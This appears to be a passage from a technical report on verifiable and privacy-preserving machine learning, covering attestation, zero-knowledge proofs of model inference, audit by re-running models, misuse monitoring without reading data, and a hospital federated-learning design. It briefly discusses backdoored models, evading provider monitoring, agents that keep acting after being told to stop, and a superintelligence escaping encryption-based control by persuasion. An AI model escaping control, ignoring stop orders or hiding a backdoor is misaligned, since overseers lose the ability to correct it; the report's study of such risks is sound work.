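Large data sets don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from disk in random order. It hashes each record as it reads it because the operator could change a record after the program has measured it. The program turns the records into numbers and multiplies them modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. For example, if three records become 3, 5 and 7 and the modulus is 11, the product is 105, or 6 modulo 11. Each number depends on the record's position in the data set, which exposes any swapped records.

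Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, on top of the TEE's own overhead. Measuring records from disk takes much longer. Measurement increased the time needed to calculate statistics on a large collection of books from 332 to 577 minutes, or by 74%. The paper gives 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. When the data fitted in memory, measurement added almost no time.

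The signed statement is reliable only if the hardware is secure. The design's threat model excludes physical attacks, so an institute that used the TEE.fail attack on its own server could sign a statement about training that never took place.

### Public logs and reproducible builds

A measurement is only a hash, so the hospitals need to know which program it stands for. A transparency log publishes the hash of every version the company may run. The log's operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that a log of a million entries contains a certain version, the operator sends about 20 hashes that a hospital can use to recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. The hospitals should also compare roots with one another, because a dishonest operator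 could show different logs to different people.

The log shows that the company disclosed a version, but that version may still contain a backdoor. An outsider needs the source code and a reproducible build to look for one, and the build's hash should match the hashes in the log and the attestation. Even a date that the compiler inserts into the file would change the hash, so developers have to remove such differences.

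If the company doesn't publish its source code, outsiders can examine only the finished program, where a backdoor is harder to find. If it publishes the code without a reproducible build, reviewers may be reading a different program from the one that runs.

Trail of Bits' warning about data left out of the measurement also applies to the model. If the approved program loads whatever weights file the operator chooses, its measurement is the same whether it runs the advertised model or a cheaper one. The same problem arises with a hidden prompt, a limit on the length of answers, or a setting that saves users' requests. The developers can build these inputs into the measured program, or have the program hash them and include the hashes in the signed report. An auditor should ask for a list of everything the program reads after it starts.

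### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The provider first commits to the weights, for instance by publishing the root of a Merkle tree built from them.

The provider then expresses the model as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. Additions and multiplications translate directly. For functions such as softmax, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. Designers also have to keep values below the modulus so that a large number isn't treated as a small one.

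Most of a model's computation consists of sums of products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. For example, suppose the provider claims that f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
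2. The verifier picks a random x, such as 4, where 5x + 3 is 23. The provider sends f(4, y) = 7y + 8, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15. They add up to 23.
3. The verifier picks a random y, such as 6, where 7y + 8 is 50, and checks that f(4, 6) is also 50.

A provider that claimed a sum of 12 would have to send a false expression in the first step, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false expression almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. The provider would then have to defend another false sum in the next step, and so on until the last check exposed it. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 steps.

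In a real proof, f contains the model's weights and intermediate results, and the provider uses the commitment to prove the final value. The provider derives the random numbers by hashing its own messages, so it can produce the proof without the verifier. A client can then check the proof with the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

### The largest models so far

The table compares results for large models. The systems use different hardware and prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. One MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.

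| System | Model and text | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s for the version with 7 billion weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 s |

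The zkLLM times come from Xia and colleagues and from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured the smaller version.

Anthropic released FlashProve as a research prototype in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. Only about 17 billion of the model's weights are active for each token, which reduces the work. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary software. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model.

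*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof for 4,096 tokens took 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as in a faster 8-bit system. The proof cost 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. Proofs for 1,000 such requests a day would take the hospitals about 26 GPU-hours and cost $64. Both slowdowns are far smaller than the roughly 10,000-fold slowdown of encrypted inference, because the provider can read the data while it calculates. This also means that a proof doesn't hide a patient's record from the provider.

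Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some information about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about them.

Other claims need more evidence. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but it hasn't published its code, according to Infobae. The company calls these alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove answers from unmodified commercial software. The main timing, 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and part of the zero-knowledge argument is unfinished.

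### Whole numbers and partial coverage

Sable and FlashProve both generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which makes every result exactly repeatable. This version behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg found that the two chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The whole-number version scored 81.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original.

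To pass an exact check, a provider has to serve FlashProve's whole-number version of the model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary software matched that version's output at every position. Such a mismatch doesn't show that the provider used another model. FlashProve can also allow some differences, but passing this looser check doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

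Clients also need to know which tokens a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. Solberg points out that it doesn't check random sampling and would accept a truncated answer as complete. Sable's proofs cover every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule, but Sable is Solberg's own system and FlashProve is a competitor.

### Proving how a model was trained

Training is harder to prove because it repeats a similar calculation many times and each step depends on the one before. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with defining zero-knowledge proofs of training and describes a later system, Kaizen, that combines proofs across many steps.

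Most proofs for language models cover only fine-tuning with small adapters. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 14 to 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step with rank-8 adapters, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 0.2 seconds.

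Proofs are more practical for the hospitals' smaller model. VeriDP, which Xia and colleagues also review, lets a participant prove that it clipped each record's gradient and added the promised noise. This would expose a hospital that skipped the clipping, which the server couldn't otherwise see because of secure aggregation. For models with up to 11.2 million weights, the proof takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record on one processor core. Each hospital processes 5,000 records in each of 100 rounds, so at the slowest rate its proofs would take about 49 days on one core or a day and a half on 32. Xia and colleagues identify memory as the main limit.

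An auditor can also check the finished model instead of its training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. The estimated proving time for a model with 13 billion weights is 131 seconds. This estimate is the sum of times from tests of individual operations, so a complete run might take longer. The auditor can't tell from the score which data trained the model.

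### Checking by running the model again

An auditor who is allowed to use the weights can repeat a request and compare the answers. Each check takes about as much computation as an ordinary run, but the auditor needs to check only a sample. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider has to commit to its records before learning which ones the auditor will check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes this kind of sampling for monitoring AI computing.

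Verification is difficult because honest runs of the same model can differ. GPUs round intermediate results, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order often depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A tiny difference can change one token, which may then change every later token.

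*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study of 12 hardware and software configurations in which the outputs of reasoning models diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens. Outputs can also differ on one machine. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated requests with the same settings matched the first answer exactly.

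Fixing the order of calculation makes results repeatable, but only within one type of GPU, and it slows matrix products by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, replays it in a fixed order and goes back whenever a token differs. *Vosti* (2026) restricts the server to calculations that give identical results under different loads. Exact repetition matters most when money depends on the check. *EigenAI* (2026) warns that even one differing bit would make it impossible to tell an honest disagreement from fraud.

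Auditors can also allow for small differences, as *TOPLOC* does by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. It might still miss a substitute model that a provider designed to pass the check.

Sampling can also reduce the computation needed for cryptographic proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* commits to all 163 parts of a calculation with a model of 70 billion weights, but proves only five. If the five are chosen at random, a provider that cheated in one part would go undetected about 97% of the time, while one that replaced the whole model would be caught. The run still took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it for the whole-number calculation before the proof.

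### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the provider used the weights behind a particular commitment. The client still has to learn from someone trustworthy which model that commitment represents. Anyone can recompute the commitment if the weights are public. If they are secret, a regulator could test the model behind the commitment and publish the results, and hospitals could then check that their answers come from the model the regulator tested.

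Hospitals need tests to establish whether the model is good, because a valid proof shows only that the provider ran the committed weights correctly. A model that underestimates the risk for women or contains a backdoor still produces valid proofs. A proven test score applies only to the records in that test. A model could score 95% on a public test because its training data included those records, then do much worse on new patients. Each hospital should test the committed model on its own recent patients before relying on the proofs.

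## Keeping safety checks when the operator cannot read the data

A hospital can use a proof to check which model a provider ran, but the provider also wants to know how customers use it. Providers of large language models usually look for misuse by running automated checks on prompts and answers and having staff read some of what the checks flag. Neither method works in its usual form if the provider can't read the data.

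### Why providers want to read more than one request

By default, OpenAI keeps the prompts and answers that pass through its API for up to 30 days to investigate abuse. Approved customers can instead choose zero data retention, where OpenAI discards the text after processing it. Automated checks then examine each request separately.

Some misuse is visible only when several requests are read together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that requests made with a stolen login can also look ordinary one at a time.

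In June 2026, Anthropic began storing all prompts and answers for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention. A small group of approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

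### What each arrangement leaves visible

| Arrangement | What the provider's staff can see | What automated checks can read |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day logs at the provider | Account, traffic and, for some staff, flagged text | Every stored request |
| Zero data retention | Account, traffic and flags | Each request while the model processes it |
| Logs held by the customer | Account, traffic and alerts | The customer's stored requests |
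| TEE | Traffic, flags and usually the account | Whatever the program inside the TEE may check |
| Multi-party computation | Account, timing and text length | Only what the parties agree to compute |
| Homomorphic encryption | Account, timing and text length | Nothing, unless the customer decrypts the result |

Zero data retention limits what the provider keeps, but the provider's machines still handle readable text. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the operator's equipment can only route the traffic, but a program inside the TEE can still read the prompt and check it. With homomorphic encryption, no program on the server can read the prompt. The server could run a misuse classifier on the encrypted text, but the result would also be encrypted, and the provider would learn it only if the customer decrypted and reported it.

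### A classifier that releases only a flag

Inside a TEE, the program can pass each prompt and answer to a classifier, a model trained to recognise misuse. The user gets the answer, and the provider gets only a message giving a category and a severity. With ten categories and three levels of severity, there are 31 possible messages, including "no problem", so each carries less than 5 bits of information. That is far too little to reproduce a prompt, but even one bit can be sensitive. For example, if "HIV" were a category, a message could reveal a diagnosis.

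Flags are also hard to interpret without the text. Suppose 10 of a million daily requests are harmful, and the classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The provider receives about 1,009 flags, of which nine are correct. Staff might sort these quickly if they could read the requests, but with only the flags they have to ask the customers or risk blocking innocent ones.

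Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are difficult because a new classifier changes the program's measurement, so users need a way to check the new version. The measurement has to cover the classifier, or the operator could replace it with one that searches for something else.

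OpenAI was testing private inference with a few customers in November 2026. Metz reports that the technique would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing.

### Logs that the customer keeps

The two laboratories' other new systems store the text where the provider's staff can't read it and let software search it for patterns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing in August. Customers store their prompts and answers on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert, but its staff "do not receive access to the customer content even when it is flagged". A customer can share the text to appeal. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law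 requires it to report such material.

Anthropic opened a public beta of its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in November. The 30-day requirement remains, but the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software to scan the logs in occasional 15-minute sessions. The customer receives an alert with details, and Anthropic receives an alert but no access to the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards itself.

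Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that regulated companies wanted their own people to review flags, because they are already cleared to read legal or medical material. This also gives the customer more work. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it. A question about a lethal drug dose may be part of a crime or of ordinary toxicology. A hospital can usually tell which from the patient's record, but only if someone is available to check it.

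### Checks on the device or the account

A provider could run a safety classifier on the user's device before the data is encrypted. This would work even with homomorphic encryption, but the provider would depend on a machine it doesn't control. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) adds that processing data on a device can slow the device down and limits quality, because only small models fit there.

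An early proposal, *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017), described an encrypted neural network that would search for signs of crime without exposing either the model or the rest of a person's data. The prototype was a spam filter. Such a design protects innocent people from having their messages read, but it also prevents them from checking what the detector is looking for.

The provider can monitor account-level signals without reading the text. Besides the account checks and request limits used against model copying, it can look for sudden changes in traffic. Such changes can reveal a stolen login, but a hospital that starts analysing 1,000 notes every night may look just as suspicious. Services that hide users' identities, as Meta's does, lose most of these signals.

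### Statistics without individual records

Cheu and colleagues describe a Google system that measures how people use AI features without letting analysts see any single record. One application sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic:

1. A phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and their privacy settings. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy is in a public log.
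2. A key service in a TEE releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in TEEs.
3. A language model with 4 billion weights reads each transcript separately and assigns it a topic. The program resets the model's internal state after each one.
4. Another program counts the topics and adds noise. Only the noisy totals leave the TEE.

The privacy guarantee holds whatever instructions the analyst gives the language model. Even if the instructions single out one recording, the noise hides its effect on the totals. The key service also records which uploads the system has already used and keeps this record with the keys, so an operator who erased the record to reuse the data would lose access to the data too.

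The system has to add noise to every result that depends on the data, including its own settings. It decides how much noise to add by estimating the 83rd percentile of the number of groups each upload contributes to. Cheu and colleagues show that if this estimate were exact, an attacker could use it to learn whether Alice's upload also belonged to an embarrassing second group. The attacker could mix her upload with 82 fake ones that contribute to one group each and 17 that contribute to two. Alice's number would then be the 83rd of 100, so the estimate would reveal it. The system therefore adds noise to the estimate.

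The guarantee covers one upload, not everything a person uploads, and the usual side channels of TEEs remain open.

These statistics can show a provider where its rules need tightening, but they don't identify who is misusing the system. If each upload counts towards one topic and epsilon is 1, the noise typically changes a total by about one. The provider could see that 3,000 uploads concerned fraud, but couldn't reliably tell a single case from none, and wouldn't learn who sent any of them. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that also summarises conversations in aggregate, but relies on tests rather than a mathematical limit to show that its summaries contain no private data. Anthropic used the system's findings to ban a network of automated accounts that produced spam. This required linking the pattern to particular accounts, which differentially private totals are designed to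 prevent.

### The dispute over built-in scanners

Privacy advocates fear that a scanner built into a service for one purpose will later be used for others. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check each photo against known images of child abuse before uploading it. Security researchers objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple later dropped the plan.

The laboratories' current terms allow them to widen monitoring. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, and its staff may then read flagged content when "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may change or withdraw the temporary zero retention it offers during the move to the new system. The list of models with mandatory storage grew from two in June 2026 to six in November, although the four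 additions were new versions of the first two.

Stored conversations can also be used for purposes unrelated to safety. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how OpenAI had to hand over 20 million user chats in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times. A scanner that stored nothing would leave less to hand over, but it couldn't compare requests made on different days.

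Supporters of monitoring point to the damage that powerful models can do. Help Net Security cites an operation, documented by Anthropic, that targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Monitoring can also protect the customer, for instance when an agent exceeds its task or, in OpenAI's example, keeps acting after being told to stop.

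This is a good argument for comparing requests over time, but it doesn't show how long a provider should store them. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not argued that detection needs exactly 30 days. The laboratories' announcements give no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

Attestation could partly address the advocates' fear. If the measured program included the classifier and the list of permitted flags, and a public log recorded every version, users could detect a change before sending more data. They couldn't prevent the change, and if the provider kept the classifier secret, they might not learn what the new version searched for. Neither laboratory mentions such a log in its announcement.

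The need for a scanner also depends on the model. The hospitals' 10-million-weight model can only estimate a disease risk, so the main concerns are attempts to copy it or extract patient data. Request limits and differential privacy address these without anyone reading a query. The case for checking content is much stronger for a general model that can write and run attack software.

### Can encryption make a powerful model safe?

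In a 2017 tutorial, Andrew Trask, who later co-wrote the paper on structured transparency, made the more ambitious proposal that people could use encryption to control an AI system far more capable than they are.

His demonstration trained a small neural network with homomorphically encrypted weights on readable data. In the toy scheme from earlier, a key of 7 encrypts the weight 2 as (12, 8). A computer without the key can multiply both numbers by an input of 3 to get (36, 24). The key-holder subtracts 7 × 36 from 24, which gives 63 modulo 97, and divides by 10 to get 6.3, which rounds to 6. The computer has calculated 2 × 3 without learning the weight or the answer. It can calculate encrypted corrections to the weights in a similar way, and so train the network without reading the weights.

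Trask concluded that people could train a valuable model on machines they didn't trust, because a thief would get only encrypted weights. The model's predictions would also be meaningless without the key, so a human key-holder could decide whether to unlock the whole model or, more safely, one prediction at a time. He argued that the outside world would in effect be encrypted to the model, which would give people power over even a superintelligent system.

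Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, liked the demonstration but disputed the second conclusion. One objected that the central problem is a model pursuing the wrong goals, which a key does not correct. The arithmetic supports this objection, because the encrypted calculation gives the same answer as an ordinary one. If a model would recommend a harmful treatment without encryption, its decrypted output will recommend it too.

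Commenters also pointed out that a confined superintelligence might persuade someone to release it or find a less direct way out. The key-holder has to decrypt an answer to use it, and a persuasive or subtly harmful answer can cause harm at that point. The problem is worse for agents, because if an agent takes a thousand steps, a person must either approve a thousand decrypted commands, which causes fatigue, or let software decrypt them automatically, which removes the human check.

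Some readers defended a narrower version of the idea. One thought it might work for a system that had no direct contact with the world and could not persuade anyone. Another read the proposal as a way to stop criminals from altering a model before it became powerful, not as a solution to the problem of control.

Protection against theft and unauthorised use is the part that still works, and it no longer requires homomorphic encryption, which is far too slow for large models. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a faster method, in which the provider encrypts the model and releases the key only after checking a trusted execution environment's attestation. Several owners can also share control, an idea that Trask later promoted as "multiowner governed" AI. The 20 hospitals could split the key so that at least 14 had to agree before a new machine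 could run their model. Refusing the key would keep the model off that machine, but it wouldn't delete a copy that someone had already decrypted.

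## Combining the protections in one system

The 20 hospitals can't use every protection described so far, because some are incompatible and others are too slow. Their choice depends mostly on whom they distrust. *Prismo* (Njungle, Jahns and colleagues, 2025) compares 74 frameworks for private machine learning by ten features, such as the threat model, the running time, and whether they protect the data, the model or both. Its software recommends a framework for a given set of requirements, but the hospitals still have to work out those requirements themselves.

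### Six decisions for the hospitals

The first decision is whether the data may leave its owner, because this determines what a thief could reach if every other protection failed. If the hospitals could upload encrypted records to TEEs in an independent data centre, the rest of the design would be simpler. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) suggests this arrangement for groups of organisations. With 100 numbers per record, each hospital would upload about 2 megabytes once, instead of 4 gigabytes over 100 rounds of federated learning. But an attacker who broke the hardware's protection would get the records themselves. Suppose the hospitals' rules therefore require all records to stay on site, so the hospitals need federated learning.

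The hospitals next decide not to trust the server, because a thief could take over even a well-meaning institute's machine. They mask their updates, set the threshold at 14, verify one another's keys when they sign the contract, and mix a hash of the current model into the masks. A TEE on the server could discard outliers more easily, but it would expose every update if an attacker broke it, so the hospitals prefer masks.

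The hospitals also have to decide how far to trust one another. A contract may deter a hospital's managers, but it won't stop malware or a clerk who edits diagnoses. Limiting the size of each masked update works badly with differential privacy, because the limit has to leave room for the noise. To protect patients even if six hospitals conspire with the server, each hospital adds noise of 2.7C per weight. Across 10 million weights, this noise has a norm of about 8,500C, while the clipped gradients of 5,000 patients add up to at most 5,000C. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradients, so their sum can have a norm of about 9,900C, and the limit has to be at least that high. A dishonest hospital could leave out the noise and use the whole allowance to push the model in one direction, almost twice as hard as 5,000 properly clipped records could.

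The hospitals therefore need evidence that each of them ran the agreed training program. Zero-knowledge proofs of the clipping and noise would take each hospital about a day and a half on 32 processor cores. *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, by Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, describes a method that needs less computation. Every participant trains inside a TEE, and the others check its attestation whenever they connect. Each participant also commits to its data before training by revealing the root of a Merkle tree, and the TEE checks every block of data against that root. A hospital can still commit to false records, but it can't change them in response to the model during training. In an early test on a small image task, the TEEs and commitments reduced training speed by about 5%. The checks slowed reading from disk by up to 40%, but training usually spends most of its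 time on calculation.

Guo and colleagues also put the server in a TEE, while the hospitals in this example rely on masks at the server. A hospital that breaks into its own TEE can then corrupt its own update but still can't read any other hospital's.

All 20 hospitals receive the model, and anyone who steals a copy can query it without limit. The training program therefore has to add noise that protects each patient. The hospitals must decide this before training, because they can't recall an unprotected model once copies have been distributed.

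The need for encrypted inference depends on who may query the model. Doctors at the 20 hospitals can use their own hospital's copy, so their queries never leave the building. If outside clinics also want predictions, the institute can run the model in a TEE at an independent data centre and limit each clinic's requests. Clinics that don't trust the TEE hardware would need homomorphic encryption.

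Finally, the hospitals have to decide what they must prove to outsiders. A regulator may ask which program and data produced the model. The hospitals can show much of this with the attestations, the data commitments, a public log of the approved programs and a hash of the finished model. They have to plan for this before training starts, because a commitment made afterwards wouldn't show which data they had used.

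| Layer | Adversary it stops | Added cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training | Thief or server operator who wants the raw records | 4 GB uploaded per hospital over 100 rounds | Updates can reveal records |
| Masked updates | Server operator with up to six conspiring hospitals | 26 to 46 MB per update instead of 40, and five exchanges per round | The sum remains visible |
| Hash of the model in the masks | Server that sends hospitals different models | Very little | Server can send everyone the same altered model |
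| Attested training and committed data | Hospital that alters its update, or changes its data during training | About 5% in an early test | False records, and staff who attack their own hospital's TEE |
| Patient-level noise | Anyone who holds or queries the model | Lower accuracy, especially for small groups, and possibly more rounds | Epsilon is still about 6.2, and facts about a whole hospital may leak |
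| Contract and access controls | Careless or disloyal staff | Staff time | One break-in exposes the weights, and identical copies hide its source |
| TEE and request limits for outside clinics | Cloud administrators, and clinics that try to copy the model | Under 1% to 39% slower | Physical attacks, timing, and copying through many accounts |
| Public log and signed statements | Institute that uses a different program or model | Under 11% for common operations | The approved program may contain a flaw |

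The measurements in the table come from separate tests on different machines, so the complete system could be slower than they suggest. Most of the layers add little computing time. Doctors would mainly notice the effect of the noise, which makes the predictions less accurate.

### PriMIA, an early combination

PriMIA, a free software package for medical images, combines federated learning, secure aggregation, differential privacy and encrypted inference. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues described it in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) and tested it on children's chest X-rays.

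An earlier paper on the project, *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2020), used three computers in place of three hospitals. The computers took an 18-layer network that had already learned from ordinary photographs and trained it on a public collection of X-rays to distinguish healthy lungs, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Secure aggregation hid each computer's update, on the assumption that all parties were honest but curious. With three participants, two that colluded could still have recovered the third's update by subtraction.

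The model correctly classified 88% and 89% of the images in two test sets from clinical practice. A model trained on all the data in one place reached 90% and 91%, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference on the first set. These results don't include the accuracy lost to differential privacy, which the earlier paper did not cover. The 2021 paper describes the final model as performing on par with models trained without the protections.

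Two radiologists each classified 79% of the 145 images in the first test set correctly. They were better than the model at recognising healthy lungs (96% compared with 88%), but one recognised only 47% of the bacterial cases and the other only 41% of the viral ones. The model's advantage was therefore in telling the two kinds of pneumonia apart. A comparison with only two people is weak evidence about radiologists in general.

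For encrypted inference, PriMIA used multi-party computation between the image's owner and the model's owner. Compared with SecureNN, an earlier system, the method reduced waiting time by 35% when messages took 10 milliseconds to arrive and by 47% when they took 100 milliseconds. The reduction was larger on the slower network because the method needs fewer exchanges of messages.

The team also tried to reconstruct X-rays using the attack by Geiping and colleagues and recovered nothing usable. The test covered only that attack, but the differential privacy in the 2021 version limits what any attack can learn from the model.

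### Google's system of September 2026

In Google's new system for training keyboard models, by contrast, phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues describe the system, which builds on the architecture of Eichner and colleagues. The data has the same safeguards as in Google's system for usage statistics, including a publicly logged access policy and a key service that runs in TEEs. Here the policy contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that may run it. One TEE runs the program and shares the work with other TEEs after checking their attestations. Only models trained with noise leave the TEEs.

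The program adds all the noise itself, so an operator can't weaken the protection by filling a round with fake phones. The older system calculated gradients on the phones and combined them with secure aggregation. A determined phone owner could inspect the app's part of that process but couldn't check the server's part.

The new system also reaches more phones. In the older system, a phone had to be available when the server formed a group for the next round, and then finish its calculation without interruption. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never completed it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, although the six days cover only data collection, while the older system's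 38 days include training.

Collecting the data first also lets the program decide when to use each upload. The Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 uploads in each, a total of 19.5 million uses, and most uploads were used only once. In the older system, phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, were more likely to take part.

Spacing out the uses of each phone's data evenly reduces the noise needed for the same privacy. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the older system could have used one phone's data eight times, with at least 561 rounds between uses. The new system used it at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. To keep rho at 0.232, the older system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, compared with 5.16 for the new one.

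Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a rho of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model after adjustment to the same noise method. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months. At a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, the simple formula given earlier converts these rhos to epsilons of about 4.7 and 8.3, so epsilon fell by a little less than half while rho fell by two thirds.

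All these results come from Google's own measurements, and Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration per model. So far, the models have had at most 10 million weights. Training much larger ones efficiently may require GPUs inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines.

The guarantee also depends on AMD's and Intel's processors. Eichner and colleagues say their first version cannot withstand physical attacks, side-channel attacks or flaws in those processors.

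### Is this still federated learning?

Phones in the new system upload their training data, which federated learning originally avoided. Google had already changed its definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) to one based on participants' control over their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymise it. Guo and colleagues keep the older meaning, in which participants train together without exchanging their data. They treat central training in a TEE as an alternative to federated learning because it requires much more trust in the hardware.

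The new definition has a reasonable basis. Keeping data on a phone never guaranteed privacy, because model updates can leak the data. In the new system, anyone can read the training program in the log, even without owning a participating phone, which is better evidence than a promise about what happens on a server.

However, the new design can expose more when it fails, because an attacker could get the training data itself instead of gradients. Users who keep their data on their phones can decline to join the next round, but once they upload it, they rely on the key service to enforce the policy and delete the key on time.

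If the hospitals' rules forbid records from leaving the building, Google's design breaks those rules even though Google calls it federated. Buyers of any "federated" product should therefore ask whether records or only updates leave the site, and where the supplier's software decrypts them.

### Failures between layers

A system can leak even when each layer works as designed, usually because one layer relies on something that no other layer checks.

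Keys are a common weak point. One stolen copy of a shared encryption key exposes every hospital's updates, and a stolen signing key can do similar damage. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, phones can accept a policy that Google has signed and published in the log. Someone who misused the signing key could approve a policy that adds no noise. The log would record the policy, but phones might upload data before anyone noticed. The design allows phones to require a second signature from an independent auditor, but Google's production system did not yet use that option when Eichner and colleagues described it.

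Google's training program can also load settings when it runs, and these don't appear in the public log. Suppose the hospitals' program read its noise multiplier from a file loaded this way. Over 100 rounds, a multiplier of 10 gives a rho of 0.5 and a multiplier of 1 gives a rho of 50, but the program's hash is the same in both cases. Google's example policy prevents this by including a maximum rho of 0.58 in the logged program, which stops if the calculated value is higher. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes another solution, in which a phone checks a hash of the TEE's starting settings before sending any data.

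Sometimes two layers can't fully check each other. Guo and colleagues wanted the server and the participants to attest the rules by which they judge one another. But each side's rules depend on the other's measurements, so neither side could finish first. Guo and colleagues solved this by leaving the participants' rules out of the participants' measurements. The server therefore can't tell from a participant's attestation which other servers that participant would trust.

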